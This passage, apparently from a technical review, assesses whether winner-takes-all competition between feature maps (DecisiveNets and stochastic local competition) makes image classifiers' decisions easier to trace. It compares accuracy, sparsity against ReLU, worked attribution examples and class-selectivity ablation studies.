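| 8 | 12.5% | 92.95% | 70.46% | 81.87% | 82.43% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 88.95% | 64.36% | 78.63% | 77.93% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 84.90% | 61.07% | 72.09% | 76.40% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 78.28% | 53.05% | 63.69% | 70.15% |

The results suggest that competition in groups of two did not reduce accuracy. Gripon and colleagues conclude that their method improved accuracy on both datasets, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is only 0.04 points, averaged over five runs, and the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from a single run and may be due to chance. The grid search also favours the competing networks, because only they could benefit from tuning sharpness, which has no effect in the ordinary network (ℓ = 1). With ℓ = 2, three of the nine combinations beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and five of nine did on CIFAR-100.

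Beyond that, the loss of accuracy depends on how hard the task is. Groups of eight lower accuracy by 2.3 points with ten classes and by 8.0 points with a hundred, although the two experiments also used different networks.

Gripon and colleagues also tried fixing the number of groups per layer instead of their size. With a single group, and so one winner per location in every layer, accuracy fell to 59.73% on CIFAR-10 and 13.39% on CIFAR-100. With 64 groups, it was 94.91% and 71.87%. A standard ResNet-18 widens from 64 maps per layer to 512, so using 64 groups means no competition in the narrowest layers and groups of eight in the widest. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas groups of eight in every layer lowered it by 2.3. Late layers may therefore tolerate stronger competition than early ones, which matters for tracing because late layers are closest to the decision.

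For the few-shot test, each network was trained on 64 of the CIFAR-100 classes. It was then given five examples from each of five classes it had never seen, and each remaining image was assigned to the class with the nearest average. Networks with groups of two and four beat the ordinary network by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The margins of error, about 0.14 points, cover variation across 10,000 draws of classes and examples but not across repeated training runs, so the gain is less certain than these margins suggest.

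The noise results are harder to interpret. Under Gaussian noise, the gain was small at ℓ = 4 and larger at ℓ = 32, where accuracy was 56.6% against 46.4% for the ordinary network. Groups of 32 also did best under shot noise (64.3% against 59.5%) and impulse noise (54.8% against 51.8%). But the network with groups of 32 loses ten points on clean images, and under impulse noise groups of 16 did worse than no competition.

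### Accuracy with random winners

The stochastic networks show much the same pattern. Panousis and colleagues tested four convolutional architectures on both CIFAR datasets, giving eight comparisons with ReLU networks trained towards the same additional objective. Networks with groups of two were within half a point of the ReLU networks' accuracy in all eight comparisons and were more accurate in six. Networks with groups of four were less accurate in all eight, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The competing networks had also discarded 21% to 40% of their components, so competition may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

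Panousis and Chatzis moved to larger datasets. Places365 has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of object. On ImageNet they used DeiT, a transformer that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. They replaced the activation function with competition only in the layers that process each patch separately.

| Group size | ResNet-18, Places365 | DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | DeiT-Small, ImageNet |
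|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 52.25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 72.5% | 77.3% |
| 4 | 51.0% | – | – |
| 8 | 49.5% | 71.7% | – |
| 12 | – | – | 77.0% |
| 16 | – | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| 24 | – | 70.5% | – |

Compared with an ordinary ResNet-18, the convolutional network gains 1.65 points of accuracy with groups of two, but loses 1.25 with groups of four and 2.75 with groups of eight. The comparison is reasonably fair because Panousis and Chatzis trained the ordinary ResNet-18 themselves with the same image augmentations, but they don't report how much the results vary across runs.

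The transformers tolerate much larger groups. DeiT-Tiny loses only 1.7 points with 24 units per group, when about 4% of the units in its competing layers are active. This may be because information can also travel through the connections between patches, where there is no competition. Panousis and Chatzis also removed several augmentations that hurt the competing transformers, while noting that ordinary transformers get worse without them. Each kind of network therefore had the training recipe that suited it, which is a sensible way to compare their best results but doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

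These accuracies also come from averaging four random draws per image, which makes group size a less reliable guide to how few maps contribute to a prediction. If one map in each pair leads by 1, the weaker map wins at least one of the four draws 71% of the time. In the first layer, about 85% of the maps would then contribute to the prediction at a given location, rather than the 50% that contribute in a single draw.

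### How many maps does competition really switch off?

Zeros also save computation, since a network can skip any multiplication by zero. Gripon and colleagues report that groups of two reduce the number of multiplications by 38% in ResNet-18 and 34% in ResNet-50. All their published counts fit two formulas exactly:

$$\text{ResNet-18: } 1{,}179{,}648 + \frac{3{,}891{,}200}{\ell} \qquad \text{ResNet-50: } 425{,}394{,}176 + \frac{872{,}415{,}232}{\ell}$$

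Each has a fixed part and a part that shrinks in proportion to ℓ. The counts therefore treat every value in the ordinary network as active, although ReLU already sets many of them to zero. *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021) reports that, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a fifth of its weights removed, the share of zeros rose from 29% in the first of four parts of the network to 66% in the last. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) also found more zeros in the later layers of such networks.

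This matters for tracing because competition shortens the list of active maps only where it removes a value that ReLU would have kept. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that maps respond independently, and as often as they do in that ordinary ResNet-18. In its last part, 34.5% of values are above zero, so both maps in a pair would respond only about 12% of the time. Groups of two would then reduce the active share from 34.5% to 28.5%, and groups of four to about 20%. These figures are only a guide, because training with competition may change how often maps respond.

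In a layer with 512 maps, groups of two allow at most 256 active maps at each location, and groups of four at most 128. By the same estimate, the typical numbers would be about 146 and 104, compared with 177 in the ordinary network. Groups of eight would leave about 62. The experiment with 64 groups per layer suggests that a ResNet-18 can use groups of eight in its widest layers and keep its accuracy on CIFAR-10. On harder datasets, keeping the accuracy means tracing a decision through more active maps.

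## Why should competition make a decision easier to trace?

Competition in groups of two reduces accuracy only slightly, so it is practical to try for anyone who wants a more explainable network. Researchers give four reasons to expect it to help. All four are reasonable, but ordinary ReLU networks share part of each advantage. Following the numbers through a single decision makes it clearer how much competition adds.

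### Four arguments

Gripon and colleagues argue that competition should make decisions easier to trace because its operations are simple. In the associative memories they started from, the neuron that receives the most signals in its cluster wins, so counting the signals fully explains the result. They expected the same simplicity to allow "guarantees about the decision process" in a deep network.

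A trained DecisiveNet still makes a simple choice between maps, but the choice no longer depends on a simple count. Its weights are ordinary positive and negative numbers, and its winners pass on values of any size, so a map wins because of a weighted sum that can have hundreds of terms. The chapter's experiments measure accuracy, computation, transfer to new classes, resistance to noise and how often each map wins, but they don't establish any guarantee.

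Panousis and Chatzis argue that a decision is easier to trace when fewer units are active. The layer they examine most closely, near the end of DeiT-Tiny, has 768 units. For each image, competition in groups of eight leaves 96 of them active, and groups of 16 leave 48. In the ordinary version of the network, about 98% were active, or roughly 750. To understand a decision, someone could look up what each of 48 units responds to, but doing this for 750 would hardly be practical.

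Competition may also push maps to specialise, which should make each map easier to name. Suppose two maps in a group start out almost alike, but the first responds slightly more to stripes and the second slightly more to spots. If only winners learn, the first map learns from striped patches and the second from spotted ones, so the difference between them grows. Srivastava and colleagues add that this reduces interference during training, because the less alike two images are, the fewer weights their active subnetworks share.

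The last argument is that each location gets a discrete code. In the nine-pixel example, the winners at the bottom left were B and D, so the code "B, D" lists every choice the layer made there. Researchers can store and search these codes, and compare two images by counting the groups in which their winners agree. Srivastava and colleagues point out that older networks with smooth activation functions have no natural dividing line between "on" and "off", so anyone who wants a code from them has to choose a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

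### One decision, traced by hand

Suppose the last layer of a network has eight maps in four groups of two, with four locations per map, and the network has to choose between "cat" and "dog". For one image, the competition leaves these winners:

| Group | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps 1 and 2 | map 1: 8 | map 1: 4 | map 2: 2 | none |
| Maps 3 and 4 | map 4: 6 | map 4: 2 | map 3: 4 | map 3: 4 |
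| Maps 5 and 6 | map 5: 2 | map 6: 10 | map 6: 6 | map 5: 2 |
| Maps 7 and 8 | map 7: 4 | map 8: 4 | map 8: 8 | map 8: 4 |

The network averages each map over the four locations and multiplies the average by one weight per class. Each map's contribution to a class score is therefore a single product:

| Map | Average | Cat weight | Adds to cat | Dog weight | Adds to dog | Adds to cat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
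| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | | 7.5 | | 7 | 0.5 |

The network's output is "cat", mostly because of map 1. Maps 6 and 8 have the highest averages, but map 6 adds the same amount to both classes and map 8 counts heavily against "cat". A list of the strongest winners would put these two at the top and misrepresent the decision.

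Competition removed 17 of the 32 values, but all eight maps still appear in the second table because each won at least one location. A list of whole maps is therefore no shorter than it would be without competition. The list is shorter only for a single location.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured contributions inside an ordinary ResNet-50. They used Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a neutral baseline to the image and adds up each unit's effect on the class score along the way. They too found that a highly active unit can lower the score. At every layer they examined, across 50,000 photographs, most of the contributions came from a smaller share of the maps than most of the activity did. Ranking maps by contribution therefore gives a fairly short list even without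 competition. Panousis and Chatzis instead rank units by how strongly they respond, although they describe the top-ranked units as the most contributing.

The next step is to find out where map 1's contribution came from. Of its 6 points for "cat", 4 came from the top left (8 × 2 / 4) and 2 from the top right. The 8 at the top left is itself a weighted sum of values in the layer before. If that layer has 64 maps and the filter covers 3 by 3 locations, the sum has 9 × 64 = 576 terms. In groups of two, at most half of these values are above zero, and in groups of eight at most an eighth. Each further layer back widens the area by one location on every side:

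| Layers back | Locations | Values | Most above zero, ℓ = 2 | Most above zero, ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 576 | 288 | 72 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |
| 3 | 49 | 3,136 | 1,568 | 392 |

These are the numbers of values one would have to look at to explain a single value in the last layer. The number of routes between them grows faster. With ℓ = 2, each of the 288 values one layer back can depend on 288 others, so there are up to 82,944 routes through two layers. There are up to 5,184 with ℓ = 8, and up to 331,776 without competition. Real layers can be wider. In the widest layers of a ResNet-18, which have 512 maps, a filter reads 4,608 values, and even groups of eight leave up to 576.

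Nobody can read thousands of routes, so any usable trace has to keep the largest contributions and drop the rest. Its usefulness depends on how much of the score the kept contributions explain. Competition could help by concentrating the score in fewer values, but it could also leave the remaining contributions evenly spread. The limits in the table can't settle this, because they depend only on the number of values, not their size.

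Summing a map's contributions over all locations can also hide how much the map matters. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that maps which strongly raised the class score at some locations tended to strongly lower it at others. A total near zero could therefore mean either that a map had little effect or that its large positive and negative effects cancelled out.

### The zeros that ReLU already provides

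The real saving is smaller than the drop from 576 to the limits of 288 and 72 suggests, because ReLU already produces zeros, as the estimates for ResNet-18 showed. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) gives these zeros as a main reason why ReLU and its variants remain dominant in convolutional networks.

Müller and Quiring (*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, 2024) measured the share of values above zero in several standard networks, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (*Bug or Feature²*, 2026) give a figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network and dataset that Gripon and colleagues used.

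| Ordinary network | Images | Values above zero after ReLU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | Shvetsov and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 59.2% | Müller and Quiring |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 51.7% | Müller and Quiring |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 50.6% | Müller and Quiring |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 51.1% | Müller and Quiring |
| DenseNet-161 | ImageNet | 39.7% | Müller and Quiring |
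| DenseNet-201 | ImageNet | 47.8% | Müller and Quiring |

Most of these networks are already close to the 50% limit for groups of two, and two of them are below it. With the CIFAR-10 figure, about 325 of a filter's 576 input values would be above zero in the ordinary network. If we again assume that maps respond independently, groups of two would shorten this list by only 28%, to about 233 values, and groups of eight would shorten it to about 72.

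The case for competition is stronger for some layers than for others. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* found fewer zeros at the output of each ResNet block than in the layers inside it. Müller and Quiring explain that the skip connection adds the block's input to its output just before the last ReLU, and because that input has usually passed through a ReLU itself, it can only increase values. Competition would therefore remove the most values at these block outputs. It also sets a firm limit on how many maps can respond at each location in every image, whereas an average of 52% allows nearly all maps to respond at some locations.

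The 98% figure from the transformer experiment is a weaker comparison because the ordinary DeiT-Tiny uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns most negative inputs into small negative outputs instead of zeros. In the example that Panousis and Chatzis print, 757 of the 768 units count as active. The six weakest they list all output −0.17, the lowest value GELU can produce, and count as active only because that isn't exactly zero.

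Shvetsov and colleagues tested how much such small values matter. They took a trained MaxViT-Tiny, a network that combines convolutions with the attention layers of a transformer, and replaced its GELU with ReLU. Before the change, 1.5% of the values after the activation function were zero. After the change and one more pass through the training images, 74% were zero, and accuracy had fallen only from 70.30% to 70.15%. If the same happened in DeiT-Tiny, a layer of 768 units would have about 200 active ones. That is still two to four times as many as the 96 or 48 left by competition, so the argument holds, but the advantage is much smaller than 98% suggests.

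### Why did this map win?

The trace so far explains the value of 8 that map 1 passed on, but not why map 1 won, since an 8 would have lost to a 9. Panousis and Chatzis acknowledge that a unit's output depends on the other units in its group as well as on its own response.

Suppose map 2 had a value of 7.9 at the top left, and that, to keep the sums short, only three of the 576 values in the layer before were above zero:

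| Input | Value | Weight in map 1 | Weight in map 2 | Adds to map 1 | Adds to map 2 | Adds to map 1's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| q | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| r | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

Input p supplies most of map 1's value but does not affect which map wins, because both maps give it the same weight. Input r adds nothing to map 1, yet it almost made map 2 win. An explanation that lists only the winner's inputs would overstate p's importance and omit r.

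In general, the margin between two maps is a weighted sum in which each weight is the difference between their filters:

$$z_1 - z_2 = \sum_i (w_{1,i} - w_{2,i})\, x_i + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The $x_i$ are the values in the previous layer, the $w$s are the filter weights and the $b$s are the biases. ResNets also apply batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each map after the convolution. In a trained network this step is linear, so we can fold it into the weights and biases and use the same formula.

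This extra work cancels the saving. Accounting for both the winner's value and why it exceeded every other map in its group requires applying each of the group's filters to every value above zero. That takes up to 576 products, whether ℓ = 2 (288 values and two filters) or ℓ = 8 (72 values and eight filters). An ordinary ReLU layer also needs at most 576, because each map is compared only with zero, so a single sum gives both its value and its margin.

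In practice, tracing a decision can take fewer calculations. In groups of eight, showing only how the winner beat the runner-up takes 144 products once the runner-up is known. The answer may also be more informative than in an ordinary network, since "this patch matched stripes better than spots" is more specific than "this patch matched stripes better than nothing". Such an answer requires the maps in a group to detect comparable things. DecisiveNets groups maps by consecutive number, so only training can make the maps in a group comparable.

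### Explanations that break down near a tie

Map 1's win over map 2 was narrow, and the decision depended on it. Suppose a slight change to the image lowers map 1's value at the top left from 8 to 7.94 and raises map 2's from 7.9 to 7.96. Map 2 now wins, so the score for "cat" falls from 7.5 to 1.51, the score for "dog" rises from 7 to 7.99, and the network's output changes from "cat" to "dog".

Gradients computed for the original decision would not have predicted this. At the top left, the slope of the cat score is 0.5 with respect to map 1 and zero with respect to map 2, because map 2 was losing there. Based on these slopes, the cat score should fall by 0.03. The slopes are correct as long as the same maps keep winning, but they don't account for the jump in the score when a winner changes.

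A jump can also spread through the network. Xiao and colleagues, who use such jumps in k-winners networks to mislead attackers, note that a slight change of winners in an early layer can radically alter the winners in later ones.

Integrated Gradients has this problem too. Its contributions add up to the change in the class score only if the score changes without jumps between the baseline and the image. In a competing network with biases, the winners can change between the two, and each change can add a jump that the sum of the gradients leaves out.

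One can deal with this by reporting each winner's margin alongside the gradients, so that a reader knows which wins were narrow. For those, one can force the runner-up to win and rerun the rest of the network. In the example, this test would show that "cat" depended on a contest decided by 0.1, which a list of contributions alone would have missed. But a large network has thousands of contests per image, and testing narrow ones one at a time misses the effect of several changing together.

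### What a list of winners leaves out

A code of winners records which map won at each position, but not by how much. Suppose map 8's value at the bottom left were 12 instead of 8, with the same winners everywhere. Its average would be 5, the cat score would fall to 6.5, and the network would output "dog", whose score is still 7. Two images can therefore have the same code but lead to different decisions. How often this happens in a trained network is an empirical question.

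ReLU networks have a discrete code too, with one on-or-off entry per map. Srivastava and colleagues found that images of the same class tend to have similar codes in ReLU, maxout and competing networks. Their results support the idea that the pattern of active units is informative, but they don't favour hard competition over ReLU. A competing layer's code has a fixed structure of one choice per group, which may make it easier to read than an arbitrary set of active maps.

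A ReLU unit can also come to specialise in some kinds of image, because it doesn't learn from inputs to which it gives no response. But two ReLU maps can respond to the same patch and both learn from it, whereas competition suppresses one of them. In DecisiveNets, this suppression strengthens slowly as the sharpness rises during training.

Even strong pressure on feature maps to differ from each other doesn't require each map to have a single meaning. Suppose map 1 wins on stripes and bicycle wheels, and map 2 wins on spots and leaves. The maps win on entirely different features, yet both are polysemantic, so we can't tell from map 1's win whether the image contained stripes or a wheel.

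Competition might encourage such mixtures. If fur and stripes often occur at the same place, separate maps for them in one group can't both be active there. Training could move one of the features to another group, which would help interpretation, but it could also produce a single map that responds to either. The arguments for competition don't show which of these happens. In the example from Panousis and Chatzis, most of the strongest winners have labels about fur and plumage, but with groups of eight the second strongest is labelled "a cucumber plant". That unit may respond to several features, or the automatic label may be wrong.

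The best reply is that a trace doesn't need every unit to respond to only one feature. When a location has few winners, their combination may make the meaning clear even if each is ambiguous. If map 1 responds to either stripes or wheels, and another winner responds to either fur or clouds, then in a photograph of an animal they more likely indicate stripes and fur. Ordinary networks allow the same kind of inference, but with more active units to combine.

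### Skip connections and random draws

Gripon and colleagues tested their method on ResNets, whose skip connections make tracing harder. A value of 8 at the end of a block might be the sum of 5 from the block's filters and 3 carried over from its input by the skip connection, so tracing it means following both parts. An influence can pass through each block or around it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible routes through the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 and 65,536 through the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50.

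Skip connections also affect who wins. Suppose two maps finish a block with values of 1.00 and 0.99. Without competition, both values pass along the skip connection and the maps start the next block almost level. With competition, the first map starts with 1.00 and the second with zero. A narrow win early on can thus become a large head start in the next contest, and the real reason for a win at the end of the network may lie several blocks earlier. (This applies where the skip connection passes the maps on unchanged. At a few points in a ResNet, it has to resize and mix them.)

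Still, addition is easy to undo. The 8 splits exactly into 5 and 3, and the 3 traces back to one map at one location, while the 5 traces back to nine locations and many maps. Skip connections shorten the trace for the part of the value that travels along them.

Random winners make a decision harder to trace, because the path can differ each time the network runs on the same image. Panousis and colleagues present this as an advantage against attackers, since different parts of the network may contribute to the scores each time. In the cat and dog example, values of 8 and 7.9 at the top left would give map 1 a 52% chance of winning there and map 2 a 48% chance. If all other winners stayed the same, the network would output "cat" in slightly more than half of the runs and "dog" in the rest.

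Averaging several runs makes the answer more stable, but the most likely list of winners may not explain that answer. Over many runs, the cat score would average about 4.7 and the dog score about 7.5, because "dog" wins by a wide margin when it wins and "cat" only by a narrow one. The averaged answer is "dog", but the most likely list of winners leads to "cat", so naming those winners would explain the wrong decision.

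A trace of such a network should therefore list each map's average contribution over the runs that produced the prediction, and how often the map won. The average contributions add up exactly to the averaged score. But the list is longer than for a single run, which weakens the argument that few units need inspecting. Always choosing the strongest map avoids this problem and loses little accuracy.

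### What a fair test would need

None of these objections proves that competition fails to help. They mean that its benefit has to come from how trained networks use it, which only a comparison can establish. Such a comparison should include:

- An ordinary ReLU network with the same architecture, data and amount of tuning, and with similar accuracy. Several training runs of each are necessary, since two runs of the same design can differ in how interpretable their units are. A second comparison network should have as many zeros as the competing one but no groups, to separate the effect of competition from that of having fewer active values. This is feasible: Shvetsov and colleagues imposed different shares of zeros on four kinds of network and found that accuracy, on average, stayed nearly flat until about 70% of values were zero.

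- Explanations of equal length. One could take the 20 largest contributions from each network and compare how much of the class score they account for. Comparing 48 winners with a list of every unit that isn't exactly zero favours the competing network from the start.

- A measure of faithfulness, such as the difference between the change in score that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. For a competing network, the experimenter should remove a winner both before and after the competition, since the two can give different results.

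- An intervention on the units that the explanation picks out. Melander and colleagues provide a model. For each ImageNet class, they identified the combination of maps in ResNet-50 whose contributions were most closely associated with it. They then removed the top maps in that combination, or kept only those, and compared accuracy on the class with accuracy on a randomly chosen other class. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the maps greatly reduced accuracy on the class and left other classes largely unaffected. Maps chosen by contribution did better than maps chosen by activity: fewer of them had to go before the network lost the class completely. The same experiment on a competing network and its ReLU counterpart would show which one allows a shorter list of maps to control a decision.

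- Alternatively, a test with people, who would see traces from both kinds of network without knowing which was which. They could then predict what each network will answer when the experimenter covers part of the image or replaces one object with another. If competition makes decisions easier to understand, their predictions should be more accurate for the competing network, or equally accurate after less time.

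## Do different classes produce different winners?

If competition makes feature maps specialise, photographs of cats should produce different winners from photographs of dogs. Researchers have recorded the winners for different classes in several networks with competing feature maps, and most of these researchers found differences. Judging these results requires knowing how large the differences would be by chance and how large they are in an ordinary ReLU network.

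### Classifying images by their active units

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava and colleagues represented each image by a submask, a code with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. In maxout networks, the unit with the largest value in its group gets the 1. They used only the second-to-last layer because they expected deeper layers to be more closely related to the class.

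They first plotted 10,000 images of handwritten digits as points, placing images with similar submasks close together. The points formed ten clusters, one per digit, for a trained ReLU network, but no visible pattern for the same layer of an untrained network. Competing and maxout networks also produced clusters after training.

They then classified each test image with the k-nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training images with the most similar submasks and picks the most common class among them. The table compares this method's error with that of the complete network. For ImageNet, an error means that the correct class was not among the top five guesses.

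| Network | Images | Complete network | Submasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fully connected | Digits | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| Competing, fully connected | Digits | 1.42% | 1.54% |
| Maxout, fully connected | Digits | 1.16% | 1.31% |
| Maxout, convolutional | Digits | 0.52% | 0.65% |
| Maxout | CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 11.36% |
| Maxout | CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 43.63% |
| ReLU, convolutional (DeCAF) | ImageNet | 19.2% | 29.2% |
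| ReLU, convolutional (Convnet) | ImageNet | 13.5% | 20.4% |

On digits, submasks were almost as accurate as the complete network for all three activation functions, and the gap was no larger for ReLU than for competition. The error rates don't show which function is best, because Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to train the competing and maxout networks but not the ReLU network. Dropout switches off random units during training and usually improves accuracy.

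The values matter more on harder images. The nearest-neighbour method had an error of 37.5% when applied to the output values of the CIFAR-100 network, and discarding the values raised the error by about 6 points. The paper reports a smaller increase of 2.26 points because it compares submasks with the values before maxout takes the maximum, which gave an error of 41.4%.

Srivastava and colleagues also used submasks to search ImageNet for images of the same class as a given image. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct images come near the top of the list. Submasks scored 58.3 for the first five results and 46.7 for the first hundred, compared with 61.0 and 49.5 for DiffHash. DiffHash has an advantage because it learns from pairs of images labelled as similar or dissimilar, while the submasks came from a network trained only to classify. The submasks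 for the whole training set of over a million images take up only about half a gigabyte.

The search is a practical use for patterns of active units, but its network used ReLU. The only winner-takes-all network in the table is a fully connected network for digits, so none of these experiments involved competing feature maps.

### Which unit wins for which digit?

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, Panousis and colleagues examined which unit wins in each group of a fully connected network for handwritten digits. The network's second layer has 50 groups of two units. For each digit, they averaged each unit's probability of winning across that digit's test images. In the ten groups they display, every digit has its own pattern of probabilities.

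They then identified which unit in each group won most often for each digit. For every pair of digits, they calculated the share of groups in which both digits had the same most frequent winner. This share was typically below 50%, which they describe as strong evidence that the winners encode differences between digits.

However, 50% is also the chance level with two units per group. If a coin toss decided the most frequent winner for each digit in each group, two digits would have the same one in half the groups on average. With 50 groups, about two thirds of digit pairs would overlap by 43% to 57%.

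Although the winners resemble a series of coin tosses, the low overlap suggests that they depend on the digit. If they didn't, one unit in most groups would probably be somewhat stronger than the other and win most often for every digit, so the overlap would be close to 100%. But the overlap would be just as low if the network had assigned a winner to each digit arbitrarily, so it isn't evidence that the units detect meaningful parts of digits.

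An overlap of about 50% could also arise if both units in a group won almost equally often for every digit. Tiny differences would then determine which came out ahead, and the overlap is the same whether that unit wins 51% or 99% of the time. The win probabilities differ between digits, which makes this explanation less likely, but Panousis and colleagues show them for only ten groups, as shades of grey.

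The average overlap also can't be lower than 44%, because ten digits have to share two units in each group. With the most even split, five and five, 20 of the 45 pairs of digits still have the same winner. A split of six and four gives 47%, and seven and three gives 53%. If the average is below 50%, most groups must divide the digits almost evenly, with neither unit dominating.

Competition doesn't always produce class-specific winners. In their 2021 paper on adversarial attacks, Panousis and colleagues recorded winners for the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a layer of 16 units. With groups of two, the win probabilities stayed essentially the same when an attacker altered the images to fool the network. They took this as a sign that the winners encode stable differences between classes. With groups of four, each unit won about 25% of the time for every class, which is the chance level. This network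 was also less accurate, at 51.0% compared with 87.2% for groups of two. They suggested that the layer was too small, since only four of its units could be active for each image.

A unit with an average of 25% could still win clearly on a quarter of the images in each class and lose clearly on the rest, but its win share would then give no information about the class.

### Two classes in a ResNet-50

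DecisiveNets are the most relevant case because they make feature maps compete in a modern convolutional network. Gripon and colleagues counted how often each map won in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They write that each map should ideally win about equally often, because a group then carries the most information. In a group of two maps, an even split gives one bit per location, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47 bits.

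Some maps won far more often than others. Gripon and colleagues suggest that highly selective maps reflect features of particular classes and so help classification. They may be right, but a map that wins at 5% of locations could be either specialized for certain classes or just a weak filter, and we can't tell which from an uneven split across all images. Gripon and colleagues also suggest using the imbalance to decide which maps to remove from a network, which would make sense mainly for weak filters.

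For groups of two, Gripon and colleagues plotted the win shares of the first 12 maps in three layers, using images from the first two CIFAR-100 classes. The shares were almost the same for both classes in layer 1, slightly different in layer 21, and considerably different in layer 48, near the end of the network. This is consistent with early layers detecting general features and late layers detecting features specific to certain classes.

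The comparison covers six groups per layer and one of the 4,950 pairs of classes, in a single network. It also lacks a ReLU baseline, such as the share of locations at which each map in an ordinary ResNet-50 is above zero. Without one, the differences in layer 48 can't be attributed to competition, because any network that averages its last maps to compute class scores can separate two classes only if some of those averages differ. The easiest way for an average to differ is for the map to be active at more locations for one class than for the other.

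Ordinary networks show a similar trend. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each map favoured a single class in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On both datasets, maps in deeper layers favoured single classes more strongly.

Panousis and colleagues (2022) came closest to a matched comparison. They trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted values, on the features of two VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10, one with competition in groups of two and one with ReLU. Using features from the last convolutional layer, the classifier reached 32.2% accuracy with competition and 31.2% with ReLU. Using the networks' final features, it reached 93.4% and 92.9%. Competition may therefore make the class slightly easier to read from the features. But the gain is small, the network with competition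 had also discarded some of its components, and the classifier used the values as well as the identity of the winners.

They also show two competing maps from the first layer beside two ReLU maps. The ReLU maps overlap heavily, while the competing maps don't overlap at all. The competition rule prevents two maps in a group from being active at the same location, whatever the maps have learned, so the lack of overlap doesn't support their claim that the features are more diverse.

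### Does the decision depend on these differences?

Different win shares show that a layer contains information about the class, but not that the network uses it. In the cat and dog example, map 6 had the same weight for both classes. If it won at 90% of locations in photographs of cats and 10% in photographs of dogs, anyone could guess the animal from its win share, but the map would still have no effect on which score was higher.

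A map could also win equally often for both animals and still determine the outcome, because win shares don't measure the size of the winning values.

Changing a network's pattern of active units can show whether the network depends on it. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, ran a similar test on image classifiers whose activation functions preserve the sign of each value. In residual networks, accuracy barely changed when they replaced the size of every value in every layer with random noise but kept the signs, whereas it fell to chance when they flipped 20% of the signs.

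This goes further than the nearest-neighbour results because it shows that these networks depend on the pattern, not just that the pattern contains similar information. It also suggests that two images with the same pattern would rarely lead to different decisions, although they could in principle. However, the networks had no competing groups. The experiment also changed many signs at once, so it doesn't show whether any particular unit matters, which is what someone tracing a decision wants to know.

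### Removing class-selective units

Researchers have studied that question in ordinary networks for years, usually with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a map's average value for the class it responds to most strongly, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A map that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a map that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a map that responds to only one.

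Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. If selective units are important, removing them should do the most damage. In a fully connected network for digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective maps tended to do less damage than removing others. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity had no relationship with importance. They concluded that understanding networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

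Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of scene, then removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With so many classes, a large drop in a few hardly changes the average. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

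With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, the worst result will look bad partly by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why removing a bed detector hurt accuracy on bedrooms in particular. Zhou and colleagues also removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

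They found that selectivity predicts this damage to single classes, though apparently not very well. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with an absolute value of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

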